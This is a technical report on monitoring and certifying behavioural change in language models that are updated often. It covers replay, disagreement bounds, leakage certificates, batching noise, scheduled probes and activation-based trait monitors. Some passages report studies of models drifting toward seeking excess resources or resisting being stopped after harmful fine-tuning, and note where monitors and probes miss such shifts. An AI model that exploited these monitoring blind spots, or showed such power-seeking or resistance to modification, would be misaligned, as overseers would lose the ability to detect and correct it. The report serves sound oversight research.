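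The gap grows with the length of the conversation. If 1% of the candidate's replies differ enough from the incumbent's to change what the user writes next, about 26% of conversations would have diverged from the recorded ones after 30 replies. Williams and colleagues tried simulating several turns, but in preliminary experiments this didn't noticeably improve their estimates. Their comparison of GPT-5.4 on old and new conversations also captures some of the effect, because users in the new ones had been reacting to GPT-5.4. The largest error in that comparison was only a factor of about 2.5, so the missing user reactions may not matter much for common faults in ordinary chat. But these are averages over all conversations, and could easily hide a serious problem in the longest ones.

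OpenAI separately tests its models on emotional topics with simulated users who respond to what the model writes. On self-harm, GPT-5.6 Sol did better than GPT-5.5 in fixed conversations, with 94.5% of its replies judged safe compared with 91.7%. With simulated users it did slightly worse, at 85.6% compared with 86.8%. Chance could explain differences this small, and the simulated users were deliberately difficult, but the fixed conversations alone would have made GPT-5.6 Sol look safer. The simulated users are also models, so they may not respond as real people would.

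Replayed traffic doesn't include users' reactions to the candidate's answers, which a system that keeps learning would use as training data. Users' responses to one Composer checkpoint, for example, become the rewards for the next. Replay can estimate how a candidate will answer today's requests, but not what later versions will learn from users' reactions to those answers.

Learning how users react to a candidate requires a trial with real users, but it makes sense to replay first. If 1% of the users of a service with 10 million daily requests tried a candidate for five hours, they would send about 20,800 requests. A fault that 1 request in 10,000 triggers would cause about two failures, which a developer could easily overlook. A replay of 200,000 conversations would produce about 20 without affecting anyone. Developers can then use the trial to concentrate on users' reactions, though five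 hours is too short to detect some that take weeks to develop, such as growing emotional dependence on the model.

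## Can unlabeled traffic show where an update changed behavior?

In replay, a grader has to decide whether each reply is good or bad. For many tasks that takes a label, a correct answer supplied by a person, and labels are slow and expensive to collect. Without labels, software can still check whether the incumbent and the candidate give matching answers to the same request. *Pay Only for Disagreement* (Balachandran, 2026) uses these matches to bound how much worse an update can be.

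A loss function gives each answer a penalty between 0 and some maximum *B*. Let the risk difference Δ be the candidate's average penalty minus the incumbent's. Where both models give the same answer, they get the same penalty, so neither can be worse and the request adds nothing to Δ. If the models disagree on a fraction ρ of requests, it follows that

|Δ| ≤ *B*ρ.

Suppose a model sorts customer emails into categories. A wrong category has a penalty of 1 and a right one has none, so Δ is the drop in accuracy, and the developer will accept a drop of less than 2 percentage points. If the candidate disagrees with the incumbent on 1% of emails, accuracy can fall by at most 1 point, which would happen if the incumbent was right every time they disagreed. The developer can therefore release the candidate without labeling any emails. In practice ρ is an estimate, but if 100 of 10,000 sampled emails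 get different answers, the 95% upper limit is about 1.2%, still below 2%. If some mistakes had a penalty of 5, the limit on Δ would be about five times as high and the developer would need labels.

The rule works only when the penalty depends solely on the model's answer and the correct answer. Balachandran therefore excludes open-ended chat, where the penalty depends on someone's judgment of the reply. The rule also compares the updated model only with the incumbent, so a mistake that both models make does not affect Δ.

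### Labeling only the disagreements

Balachandran's two-tier protocol, DISCERN, has an unlabeled tier that uses shadow evaluation on live traffic to maintain an anytime-valid upper bound on ρ. The developer can certify the candidate once that bound falls below the tolerance divided by *B*.

If the limit stays too high, the developer moves to the labeled tier, where people provide the correct answers for a random sample of the disagreements. Weighting each result by the inverse of its chance of selection keeps the estimate of Δ unbiased. The developer certifies the candidate when the upper limit on Δ falls below the tolerance and blocks it when the lower limit rises above zero. Another model can help choose which disagreements to label, and a bad choice wastes labels but doesn't bias the estimate. But the choice can't depend on how the answer turned out, so a team that labels a case because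 a user complained about it will get a biased estimate.

Balachandran tested DISCERN on 785 pairs of models, most of them small classifiers. In 1,672 audits the candidate was within a tolerance of 1 point, and DISCERN certified 56% of these without any labels. In 163 of the audits, the models disagreed on more than 1% of inputs. DISCERN needed a median of 327 labels for these, compared with 2,906 for the same statistical test when the labeled inputs were sampled uniformly from traffic. With an update every five hours, that is about 1,570 labels a day instead of 13,900. DISCERN also raised an alarm in 651 of 660 runs with a regression of at least 2 points, and in none of the 2,406 runs where the candidate was no worse.

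The 56% depends heavily on which updates Balachandran chose. Many were very mild, such as storing the weights less precisely or retraining a small classifier with a new random seed, and the typical disagreement rate for each of these types was 0.05% or less. The 70 pairs of fine-tuned language models, none with more than 1.4 billion weights, disagreed on up to 31% of inputs. An update can also come close to the formula's worst case. One change that simplified a classifier's weights typically caused disagreement on 15% of inputs and lowered accuracy by 14 points, which suggests that nearly all the disagreements were new mistakes.

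A certificate for the average can hide harm to a small group. A 1-point drop overall could be a 20-point drop for the 5% of users who write in one language. DISCERN can test groups separately. *Certifying Model Upgrades with Slice-Wise Non-Regression and Incumbent Fallback* (Zhang, Wu and Qian, 2026) presents a procedure that replaces the incumbent only if a check using labels shows that the candidate is no more than a set amount worse in every group.

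Their simulations show why the developer should require evidence of safety instead of just looking for harm. In one, a candidate slightly exceeded the tolerance for harm in one of 32 groups, each with 512 examples. A rule that released any candidate without statistically significant harm let this one through in 99.7% of trials. A rule that required statistically significant evidence that any harm was within the tolerance let it through in 2.6%.

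The stricter rule needs a lot of data. On a public dataset of digits, Zhang and colleagues kept the incumbent every time because they had too few examples to certify anything. If a candidate is exactly as good as the incumbent in all 32 groups and the tolerance is 2 points, their general formula requires about 79,000 labeled examples per group to ensure an 80% chance of passing, though sharper tests can use fewer.

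### Declaring where an update should act

Developers usually update a model to change something, and a useful change can make the model fail the unlabeled tier. In *Where Did the Update Go?*, Usama and Qadir (2026) trained a model to follow a new company policy of filing science and technology news under Business. News made up 8.9% of their test traffic, and the update changed 23.7% of the decisions on it. Those changes alone bring the overall disagreement rate to 2.1%, so the candidate would fail a 2% test even if it behaved identically on everything else.

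Labels could still show that the candidate is no less accurate on average, but they would not show that the update left behavior on other subjects unchanged, because new mistakes and new correct answers can cancel out.

Usama and Qadir have the developer declare in advance which inputs an update should affect. They call this region *E* the declared change envelope. It might be a rule, such as "news classification", or a description in words that a fixed model applies to each input. Before training, the developer publishes a hash of the declaration, a short string computed from its text. Anyone who later sees the declaration can recompute the hash and confirm that nobody has altered it. After training, the developer runs both models on traffic and counts the changed decisions outside the envelope. Leakage is the probability of such a change:

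λ(*E*) = P(*d*₀(*x*) ≠ *d*₁(*x*) | *x* ∉ *E*),

where *d*₀(*x*) and *d*₁(*x*) are the decisions of the incumbent and the candidate on input *x*.

The envelope needs to be defined before training, because a developer who defined it afterward could fit it to whatever had changed and report zero leakage. A developer could also report zero leakage by declaring all traffic in advance, so a certificate should also state how much of the traffic the envelope covers.

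This method suits an update with a narrow purpose much better than an update to a model like Composer. Cursor trains Composer on users' reactions to whatever they were doing, so an honest declaration might cover nearly all coding work and leave almost nothing outside it to test.

### How many requests does a certificate take?

The test itself is cheap. If *t* requests outside the envelope produce no changed decision, the developer can certify leakage below a tolerance ε, with error probability α, once

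(*t* + 1)(1 − ε)ᵗ ≤ α.

For a 2% tolerance and a 5% error probability, this takes 451 clean samples. Without the factor *t* + 1 it would take 149, which is about the minimum for any valid test. The factor lets the test work for every tolerance at once. If the developer fixes the tolerance beforehand, another anytime-valid test needs only 172.

Real updates leak a little, which increases the number of samples needed. With a true leakage of 1%, Usama and Qadir's simulations needed a median of 2,340 samples with the general test and 1,070 with the test for a fixed tolerance. A service with 10 million requests a day receives 2,340 in about 20 seconds, so sample size is no obstacle even on a five-hour cycle.

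An ordinary confidence limit, which appears to require less testing, wrongly certified 33% of updates whose leakage was exactly 2% when Usama and Qadir recomputed it after every five samples. The general anytime-valid test wrongly certified 0.05% of such updates, and the fixed-tolerance test wrongly certified 3.3%.

### How far narrow updates spread

Usama and Qadir measured leakage on multiple-choice and classification questions from eleven subject areas. They trained adapters for the open models Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. Besides the news policy, they trained a medical update on 2,000 medical questions and a legal update on 2,000 legal ones. The table gives results for one training run of each.

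| Update | Leakage | Share of changed decisions inside the envelope | Net accuracy change outside it, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, medical | 9.9% | 33.5% | +1.1 |
| Qwen, legal | 9.5% | 24.0% | +0.2 |
| Qwen, policy | 21.8% | 9.7% | −10.5 |
| Llama, medical | 15.9% | 25.2% | +0.8 |
| Llama, legal | 15.6% | 22.3% | −0.5 |
| Llama, policy | 30.5% | 7.6% | −11.0 |

Counting repeated runs, only about 7–36% of each update's changed decisions fell inside the declared area. None of the updates could be certified even at a 5% tolerance, but all six were certified after Usama and Qadir added a training term that keeps the candidate's answers close to the incumbent's.

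The medical update to Qwen is the most worrying case for a regression suite, because good scores hide new mistakes. The update changed 9.9% of decisions on subjects other than medicine, and accuracy on those subjects rose by 1.1 points. About 4.4% of the decisions went from wrong to right, 3.3% from right to wrong, and the remaining 2.2% from one wrong answer to another. A suite that compares total scores would show a small improvement and miss the new mistakes. Comparing the models question by question could catch them, but only on questions in the suite.

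The pattern also appears in models that Usama and Qadir did not fine-tune themselves. Ten public fine-tuned versions of the same two models changed 6–14% of decisions, while net accuracy moved by no more than 1.7 points. One, adapted for Russian, changed 14.1% of decisions on English questions.

Leakage from the policy update revealed a flaw in the training data. In the news questions, business was always option C, and science and technology was always option D. Outside news, 82–84% of the changed decisions moved to C, so the model had partly learned to choose the letter C. Shuffling the options during training eliminated the accuracy loss and reduced leakage from 21.8% to 7.9% for Qwen and from 30.5% to 11.4% for Llama.

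A developer can't avoid the problem by describing the update more carefully. Usama and Qadir used how closely each question matched the update's description or its training data to predict which decisions outside the envelope would change, and did about as well as guessing. For the medical and legal updates, how close the incumbent had been to choosing another option was a much better predictor. A short pilot run of the training also predicted the changes well in most cases, but the developer would still have had to declare 19–40% of all traffic to keep leakage outside the envelope to 5%.

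### What a leakage certificate leaves open

A certificate of low leakage limits how often decisions changed outside the envelope, but it doesn't show whether those changes were improvements. If a medical update corrects an old mistake in law, the correction counts as leakage just as much as a new mistake would. Developers still need labels to find out whether the update worked inside the envelope, where they wanted change.

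Leakage is also an average, so a low figure can hide large changes in one kind of request. In another experiment, Usama and Qadir trained Qwen to give new answers about 400 facts, using the same additional training term to limit side effects. Overall leakage was only 5.3%, but 89% of decisions changed on questions that asked for the same kind of fact about other subjects. Those questions made up 3.6% of the test traffic. They recommend a separate certificate for each kind of request that matters. This helps only if someone knows in advance which kinds matter, a weakness that regression suites share.

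### When the same model gives different answers

Some decisions change even without an update. Servers process requests in batches, whose size depends on how many other people are using the service. *CoRun* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) explains that a different batch size can change the order in which the chip adds numbers. The order affects the result because the chip rounds after every step. For example, with four significant digits, adding 0.4 to 1,000 twice gives 1,000, because each sum rounds back down, but adding the two 0.4s together first gives 1,001.

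This matters most when two answers are nearly tied. Re-batching the unchanged model altered 0.7% of Qwen's multiple-choice decisions and 0.9% of Llama's. A certificate can't show a change rate below this noise floor, so it can't rule out rare faults. To show that fewer than 1 decision in 10,000 had changed, a developer would need at least 30,000 requests with no changes, but re-batching alone would change about 210 of Qwen's.

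The noise is much worse in long replies. *MarginGate* (2026) reports that batching changed the chosen token at 0.3–1.3% of generation steps across five open models. Each token affects the ones after it, so one early change can alter the rest of a reply.

Usama and Qadir tested this on 2,000 opening messages from real chat conversations, with replies of up to 256 tokens. A larger model judged whether each pair of replies had substantially the same content, ignoring wording and minor details. Re-batching the same model changed the substance of 21.4% of Qwen's replies and 11.4% of Llama's. The medical, legal and policy updates changed 40–51%, so they clearly had an effect, but no update could qualify for a certificate at 5% or 10%. Usama and Qadir didn't check the judge's decisions against human ones, so some of these changes may be the judge's errors.

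Software can remove the noise from batching by always adding numbers in the same order. This slows the server by 34% on average, according to LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025), and Zhao and colleagues found that it cut the number of requests handled by up to 74%. Zhao and colleagues' system, CoRun, instead processes each prompt separately and then generates replies in batches padded to a constant size. It handled 15–324% more requests than software that fixes the order of addition.

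For multiple-choice decisions, this could make much stricter certificates possible, but it would not be enough for chat. Usama and Qadir also gave each model an adapter of tiny random numbers and ran it in the same batches as the incumbent. The adapter changed the substance of 23.2% of Qwen's replies and 27.6% of Llama's. Any real update would probably change at least as many, so comparing chat replies one by one can't separate a harmless update from a slightly harmful one.

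Between these extremes, the floor depends on how much the model writes. Re-batching changed only 0.2–0.5% of the models' written-out answers to the multiple-choice questions, and certificates remained possible. It changed about 5% of short factual answers and 4–7% of final answers to math problems worked out step by step. Refusal decisions on dangerous requests were fairly stable. Re-batching changed 1.0% of them for Qwen and 0.3% for Llama, and the medical update changed 1.4–2.1%. A developer could therefore test whether a chat model still refuses the same requests, even though its other replies vary too much to compare.

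### Describing changes in open chat

Another option is to compare how often a behavior occurs across many replies. *An Auditing Test To Detect Behavioral Shift in Language Models* (Richter, He and colleagues, 2024) describes a test that gives every reply a score, such as a toxicity rating, and checks whether the distribution of scores has moved by more than a chosen tolerance. The test allows repeated checking and detected changes with hundreds of prompts. Random differences between individual replies matter less because they can leave the overall distribution almost unchanged. But someone has to choose the score first, so the test would miss a fault like the goblins unless the score happened to capture it.

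Model diffing is a search for differences between models that nobody has specified in advance. In *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026) had two models answer the same 1,000 WildChat prompts. Another model listed the differences between each pair of replies, and software grouped the recurring ones. They found that the share of replies containing tables rose from 0.7% to 13.9% between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a change that was undocumented.

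This method can miss changes, and 1,000 prompts can reveal only fairly common ones. Kempf and colleagues also tested it on a model trained to assume its user was a woman. The method detected side effects of the training, such as shorter and less detailed replies, but missed the assumption itself, which the model never stated in its replies to those prompts.

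## What can monitors catch between tests?

Comparing two versions before release covers only the requests in the comparison, so some faults will still reach users. An invariant monitor automatically checks, during use, a property that every version must keep, and can catch some of these faults before the next test.

Some requirements apply to every action a model takes, such as the rule that a coding agent must never use a tool outside its permissions. Ordinary software can check each tool call against a list of allowed calls and block a forbidden one before it runs, whichever version of the model produced it.

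Most properties are harder to check. A developer may want every version to refuse a fixed set of harmful requests, to give the same answer when a user rewords a question, and to refuse, edit code or ask questions at steady rates. *Risk-Based Test Framework for LLM Features in Regulated Software* (Zhou, 2026) gives the example of an assistant in clinical research software that should explain how to configure the software but decline to recommend treatments. A model's answers vary from run to run, so one failure may mean little, and the developer must decide how many to tolerate. The evidence can come from fixed questions sent on a schedule, statistics on live use, or the model's internal activations, which are the numbers it computes between input and output.

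### Fixed probes on a schedule

A probe is a fixed question that the developer sends to the live model after every update, or every hour, to see whether the answer has changed. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (Kaplan, 2026) measured how small a change such probes can detect. Kaplan used 30 questions about whether a model would take more resources or access than its task needs and 30 about whether it accepts being stopped or modified, each in six wordings, plus 35 harmful requests. Each model version answered every probe twice, and the difference between its two sets of answers showed how much the results vary by chance.

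On the self-interest questions, the probes could usually detect a change of about 3 percentage points in Qwen3.5-9B when it reasoned before answering. In noisier setups the smallest detectable change was 6.5 to 11 points, and for the harmful requests it was 11 to 23 points. Halving the smallest detectable change takes four times as many questions, so detecting a 5-point drop in refusals would take roughly 170 to 760 harmful requests. This matters because harmless updates can weaken refusals. After Llama 3.1 8B was trained on correct medical advice, its refusal rate on the harmful requests fell by 19 points.

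Kaplan also trained Qwen on medical advice that was partly harmful. When three quarters of the advice was harmful, the model's self-interest score was only 1.2 points worse than after training on correct advice alone, which is within the noise. With reasoning switched off, the same weights scored 30 points worse. Probes run only at the default setting would have missed nearly all of this change, so a developer who lets users shorten or disable reasoning should run them with reasoning on and off.

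Averaging the probes into one score can also hide a change. In a preliminary run covering seven traits, Kaplan found that the overall score fell by 2.6 points, again within the noise, while the self-interest score fell by about 18. *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) reports a similar pattern in a Claude model whose weights Anthropic says it does not update. One component of its bias halved while another stayed the same. A developer should therefore set a separate alarm for each property, and allow for changes that come from the servers or settings instead of the weights.

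### Has the model changed at all?

People who use a model over the internet often can't tell when its provider changes it. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) introduces a way to test whether two services give the same distribution of replies. The tester sends both services the same prompts several times and counts how often pairs of replies have the same token in the same position. If replies from different services match less often than replies from the same service, by more than chance would explain, the models or their settings probably differ. To look for a change over time, the tester compares today's replies with stored ones.

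With 25 prompts and about 10 replies to each, the test detected changes such as storing the weights less precisely at a median rate of 77.4%. It also detected fine-tuning more than half the time after one pass through 1,000 examples, even when the examples were code and the prompts came from Wikipedia. Gao and colleagues audited 31 commercial services offering Llama models, at a cost of less than $1 each, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had published.

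*Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method cheap enough for hourly checks. The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token in reply, and records the probabilities of the most likely tokens. A small update to the model can shift these probabilities even if the chosen token stays the same. The method could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning, although small LoRA updates were harder. At GPT-4.1 prices, hourly checks would cost $0.14 a year, compared with $146 for model equality testing. In more than four months of monitoring 189 services, Chauvin and colleagues found 37 suspected changes.

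Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, found that only 23% of the services they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, reported token probabilities. For the rest, they look for prompts on which two tokens are almost exactly tied. Although near-ties make it hard to compare two versions' answers, they help here because a tiny change in the weights can break the tie and make one of the answers disappear. Hourly checks using five such prompts, sent three times each, cost about $2.20 a year. In a 23-day trial on 53 services, the method found eight lasting changes, one of which matched an entry in a provider's public changelog.

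These methods show that something changed, but not what changed or whether it made the model worse. On a model like Composer, they could raise an alarm every five hours just because Cursor had released an update. They are more useful for checking that every server runs the intended checkpoint. Chauvin and colleagues cite faults in Anthropic's infrastructure in 2025 that went undetected for weeks and at their peak affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4. Outsiders could also use these methods to learn that a provider has replaced a model they had tested.

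### Tracking a failure rate in live use

Live statistics cover whatever users are really doing. Composer's falling edit rate is one that software can count without any labels. For failures that someone has to grade, Podkopaev and Ramdas (2021), in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts*, describe a method with four steps:

1. Before release, estimate the failure rate from labeled test cases and calculate an upper limit on it.
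2. Add the largest increase you are willing to tolerate. The total is the alarm line.
3. After release, grade a random sample of live requests. After each one, update a lower limit on the average failure rate since monitoring began.
4. Raise an alarm if the lower limit passes the alarm line.

The lower limit is anytime-valid, so if the failure rate stays within the tolerance, the chance of ever raising a false alarm stays below a chosen level, such as 5%.

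Suppose extensive testing has put a model's failure rate at 1%, and the developer will tolerate an increase of one percentage point, to 2%. An update then raises the rate to 3%. Some of the limits that Podkopaev and Ramdas use treat the data as a series of bets. A simple version keeps a running score that starts at 1. Each failure multiplies the score by 1.5, which is 3% divided by 2%. Each success multiplies it by 0.97/0.98, or about 0.99. If the true rate is 2% or lower, the score has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so the developer raises the alarm there. At a true rate of 3%, the alarm takes about 1,400 graded requests on average.

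If a service handles 10 million requests a day and the developer grades 10,000 of them, the alarm comes after about 3.4 hours, before the next update on a five-hour cycle. By then users have encountered about 42,000 failures, 28,000 more than at the old failure rate. If the developer grades only 1,000 requests a day, the alarm takes about 34 hours, and the model goes through six more updates in that time.

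A small test before release makes the monitor much slower. If the developer had seen 10 failures in 1,000 test cases, the upper limit on the original rate would be about 1.8% and the alarm line about 2.8%. A rate of 3% is barely above the alarm line, so confirming it would take roughly 70,000 graded requests.

A long clean record also delays the alarm, because the lower limit applies to the average since monitoring began. If the first 10,000 graded requests averaged 1% and later ones averaged 3%, the overall average would take another 10,000 graded requests to reach 2%. The developer can avoid this delay by restarting the monitor at each update, but should keep the original alarm threshold so that small increases can't add up unnoticed.

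For changes that could begin at any moment, Podkopaev and Ramdas suggest starting a new test at every request and raising an alarm when any of the tests does. This greatly weakens the guarantee against false alarms. With a 5% error rate for each test, the guaranteed average is only 20 graded requests before a false alarm. To raise that average to 100,000 requests, the developer would have to wait for a score of 100,000 instead of 20, and detecting the rise to 3% would take about 5,300 graded requests.

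Podkopaev and Ramdas developed the method for fixed models whose inputs change, but the calculation works the same way if the model changes. An alarm therefore doesn't show whether the inputs or the model changed. The developer can find out by running an older checkpoint on the same requests. If the older checkpoint fails just as often, users are probably sending harder requests, and a rollback won't help.

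### Reading drift from activations

A developer with access to the weights can also look for changes inside the model. Persona vectors, which Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced in 2025, are directions in a model's activations that correspond to character traits. *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning* (Nghiem, Ho and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar method to track seven traits, including honesty, sycophancy and power-seeking.

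For each trait, they give the original model five instructions that encourage it and five that discourage it, each paired with 30 questions. The direction for that trait is the difference between the average activations in the two cases. At each later checkpoint, they run 115 neutral prompts and measure how far the average activations have moved along each direction. This check takes little compute because the model doesn't have to write any replies. A statistical model then uses the seven measurements to predict how often the checkpoint would give misaligned answers, and the monitor raises an alarm if the prediction is above 6%.

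Nghiem and colleagues tested this on 468 checkpoints from training on three datasets they had not used to set up the monitor. It missed 1.8% of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0% of the safe ones. In 20 of 24 training runs that turned dangerous, the alarm came before the model's answers changed or at the same time. These runs trained small adapters on example answers, and Nghiem and colleagues warn that the monitor may need recalibration for other kinds of training. Composer's updates use reinforcement learning and change all the weights, so these error rates may not apply to Composer.

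Kaplan applied the same directions to his Qwen models and detected changes that reasoning had kept out of the answers. In the model trained on three-quarters harmful advice, the power-seeking measurement had moved 71% as far as in the model trained only on harmful advice. But harmless training also moved the measurement. The shift from correct medical advice alone was about twice as large as the further shift from harmful content, yet it did not make the model's answers more self-interested. To interpret such a change, Kaplan recommends training a second copy of the model on comparable harmless data. That is practical when someone suspects a particular dataset, but much harder when each update combines the reactions of many thousands of users.

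### Monitors that go stale

Developers can also use activations to check individual requests. They train a small classifier, called a probe, to recognize harmful requests or personal information from the model's activations. The probe stays fixed while later updates change the activations it reads. *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?* (Duan, 2026) tested how much these changes matter in 2,520 combinations of models, probes, updates and settings.

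He measured each classifier by its AUC, the chance that it gives a random problem example a higher score than a random harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect sorting gives 1. Storing the weights less precisely lowered the AUC by 0.05 or more in under 4% of cases, but fine-tuning did so in 43–54%. Classifiers for personal information were the most fragile. Across all updates, their AUC fell by that much in 57% of cases, compared with 8% for classifiers that separate unsafe requests from safe ones that resemble them.

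The damage seems repairable. Duan found that the information a classifier needs usually survives fine-tuning but moves to a different direction in the activations. Realigning the new activations with the old ones requires no labels and repaired all 111 stale cases in which he tried it. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) describes classifiers that need less repair because they compare each input with a set of reference inputs. On one model, fine-tuning lowered their average AUC by 0.001 to 0.012, compared with about 0.08 to 0.10 for standard classifiers on a smaller model.

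Both studies tested single updates, so it is unclear how well the repairs would work after hundreds. A developer who updates a model every few hours should realign the classifiers after each update and check them on a fixed set of labeled examples, which would serve as a regression suite for the monitors.

Monitors that read text can also become outdated. Pacchiardi and colleagues point out that a monitor calibrated on the released checkpoint may keep flagging requests that the model has since learned to handle, or miss new kinds of failure. A limit on how often a coding model asks questions has the same problem. If an update teaches the model to ask useful questions about ambiguous tasks, the monitor will flag the improvement as a fault. The team then has to decide whether to raise the limit, and if it does so after every alarm, the monitor will eventually stop triggering.

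### When the alarm comes

Fresh calibration doesn't help with a property that nobody thought to state, such as a limit on mentions of goblins. Software could count thousands of words and habits, but many of the counts would change with every update, and people would have to decide which changes mattered.

Unless software can block an action in advance, a monitor raises an alarm only after some users have encountered the fault. How many more encounter it depends on how fast the developer can respond. In the example with a 3% failure rate, users encountered 28,000 extra failures before the alarm. If the rollback then took 24 hours, as it did for GPT-4o, they would encounter another 200,000. That developer would gain far more from a faster rollback than from a more sensitive monitor. Developers can speed up a rollback by keeping the last good checkpoint loaded on spare servers and deciding beforehand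 which alarms should trigger a rollback without a meeting.

Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest building circuit breakers into models that keep learning, to pause or reverse the learning when a monitor detects that behavior is becoming unpredictable. They also propose training monitors on long simulated histories of use to forecast how a model's behavior will change. This could give warning of a fault before any user encounters it, but the one working example they cite predicts changes only within a conversation.

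## Does limiting behavioral change keep old test results valid?

Most monitors detect a fault only after an update has reached users. A developer can also limit how much updates change the model, so that test results from an earlier version still roughly apply to the current one. A drift budget sets the most change a developer will accept before rerunning the tests. This would save the most time on slow tests such as red teaming, whose findings could then apply to many updates instead of a single version.

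Ordinary training doesn't keep drift within a budget by itself. In *Drift-Constrained Optimization*, Yuan, Gao and colleagues (2026) measured drift as the average KL divergence from the starting model on general prompts. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on 300,000 science questions and answers, and it drifted further throughout training. Its reasoning scores fell at first and never rose much above their starting point.

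### What a small KL divergence allows

Suppose an event, such as an unsafe reply, has probability *p* under the tested model and *q* under the updated one. Sorting all possible replies into "unsafe" and "safe" can't increase the KL divergence, so the divergence *d* between these two-outcome distributions is at most the full KL. As *q* moves away from *p*, *d* changes at a rate of (*q* − *p*)/(*q*(1 − *q*)). Because *q*(1 − *q*) is never more than 1/4, this rate is at least 4(*q* − *p*) when *q* is above *p*. Adding it up from *p* to *q* gives *d* ≥ 2(*q* − *p*)², and the same holds when *q* is below *p*. Therefore

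|*q* − *p*| ≤ √(KL/2).

By Pinsker's inequality, if the KL divergence between the tested and updated models is 0.01 nats, the probability of any event differs between them by at most 7.1 percentage points. *TMS* (2026) extends this limit to average scores, provided that each score lies between 0 and 1 and the KL is averaged over the same prompts. If the tested model refused 98% of a suite's dangerous requests, the updated one must still refuse at least 90.9%.

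That margin is useful for an average score but too wide for rare failures. Pinsker's inequality alone can't rule out a failure rate rising from 0.01% to 7%. The bound is loose here because *q*(1 − *q*) is far below 1/4 when the updated model's failure rate, *q*, is small. Solving directly for the largest possible *q* gives about 1.05%, or 0.38% if the KL is an average over the updated model's replies instead of the tested model's. At 1.05%, a service with 10 million requests a day could still go from 1,000 failures a day to 105,000 without exceeding the budget. To guarantee that the failure rate no more than doubles, the developer would need a budget of about 0.00003 nats, over 300 times smaller.

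A limit on average KL divergence also allows drift to be concentrated in a few prompts. A model could change by 1 nat on 1% of prompts and not at all on the rest, for an average of 0.01 nats. On the affected prompts, a 0.01% failure rate could rise to 63%.

Researchers don't usually choose budgets with such guarantees in mind. In *SAFE-DRIFT*, Jung, Pandia and colleagues (2026) select training examples that improve a target skill while keeping estimated drift within a budget. Their budgets ranged from 0.00001 nats in a coding experiment to 1 nat in a medical one, and they recommend tuning the budget by experiment. By Pinsker's inequality, those two budgets allow changes of up to 0.2 and 71 percentage points, respectively.

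### How the budget runs out

Even if each update stays within 0.01 nats of the previous version, the possible changes add up. After 15 updates, or about three days on a five-hour cycle, the combined limit is 106 percentage points, which rules out nothing because no change can exceed 100.

Comparing each candidate directly with the last tested checkpoint is more reliable than adding up the KL values of the individual updates, because the sum can understate the total change. For small updates, KL grows roughly with the square of the distance moved, so ten equal steps in the same direction produce about 100 times the KL of one step. Ten such updates of 0.0001 nats each could reach a limit of 0.01 nats, although their sum is only 0.001.

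Measuring behavioral change from the tested checkpoint shows when the old results no longer apply, but doesn't keep them valid. A model that keeps learning new things will probably exceed any small limit on that change eventually.

### Limiting ratios instead

A cap on probability ratios protects much better against rare failures. If the logarithm of the ratio between a reply's new and old probabilities stays between −0.1 and 0.1 for every possible reply, no event can become more than e^0.1, or about 1.105, times as likely. A 0.01% failure rate could rise only to 0.011%, and an average score could move by at most 5 points. The ratio limit compounds with each update, so a 0.01% failure rate would need about 46 updates, or nearly ten days on a five-hour cycle, to reach 1%.

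Developers usually limit the ratio for each token, but a reply's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. A cap of 0.1 per token therefore allows a 100-token reply to become about 22,000 times as likely. To keep a 1,000-token reply within 0.1 overall, the cap would have to be 0.0001 per token. *Trajectory-Aware Policy Optimization* (2026) gives the usual limits for two common reinforcement learning methods: about 0.1 per token in GRPO, and about 0.0001 in GSPO, which averages over the whole reply.

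Very tight limits can also stop the model from learning. *FlashREINFORCE* (2026) describes training runs that accepted a reply only if its average ratio per token was between 0.999 and 1.001. The rule rejected up to 99% of the data, and training collapsed. Even this rule would have allowed a 1,000-token reply to become 2.7 times as likely.

Limits used during training don't guarantee anything about the finished model either. They keep certain tokens or replies from influencing the weights, but the weights still change in response to the others. *Trust Region Masking for Long-Horizon LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2025) makes this point about ignoring individual tokens whose probabilities have moved too far, which leaves the two models just as different. A developer also can't verify a ratio cap by sampling, because the cap has to hold for every possible reply.

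KL divergence accumulates over a reply too. At 0.01 nats per token, a 500-token reply has a KL of 5 nats, and Pinsker's inequality then gives no useful limit on how much the probability of any outcome can change. Changes to early tokens matter most because the rest of the reply depends on them, so *Beyond Uniform Token-Level Trust Region in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proposes stricter limits near the start.

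Software can enforce a KL budget while the model writes. *Anchored Decoding* (2026) describes a method that reduces the risk of copying copyrighted text by tracking how much each token's probabilities differ from those of a safer model. The method adjusts the remaining tokens to keep the whole reply within a set total. A developer could use the tested checkpoint as the safer model, but would have to run both models for every reply. A total small enough to protect against rare failures would also leave little of what the new model had learned.

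### Prompts outside the measurement

All these bounds apply only to the inputs on which the developer measures drift. If those inputs are all English prompts, an updated model could match the tested one exactly on them, giving a measured KL of zero, and still behave completely differently in Welsh. Jung and colleagues warn that measuring drift on a reference set with gaps can underestimate the true drift.

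A KL budget measured on a regression suite's own prompts protects the suite's score, but checking it requires running the updated model on those prompts, which is most of the work of repeating the suite. A budget is more useful when grading is most of the work. For example, a developer could measure KL on a red team's recorded conversations without bringing the team back, but this wouldn't cover new attacks the team might have tried on the updated model.

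### Leakage and KL

KL divergence on one set of inputs guarantees nothing about another set, but it might still predict an update's side effects well. Usama and Qadir tested this on 256 trained variants of six models. They measured leakage, the share of decisions that change outside an update's declared area, and found that it had a rank correlation of 0.94 with the average KL divergence on out-of-scope inputs. A simple formula based on that average typically predicted leakage to within a factor of about 1.4.

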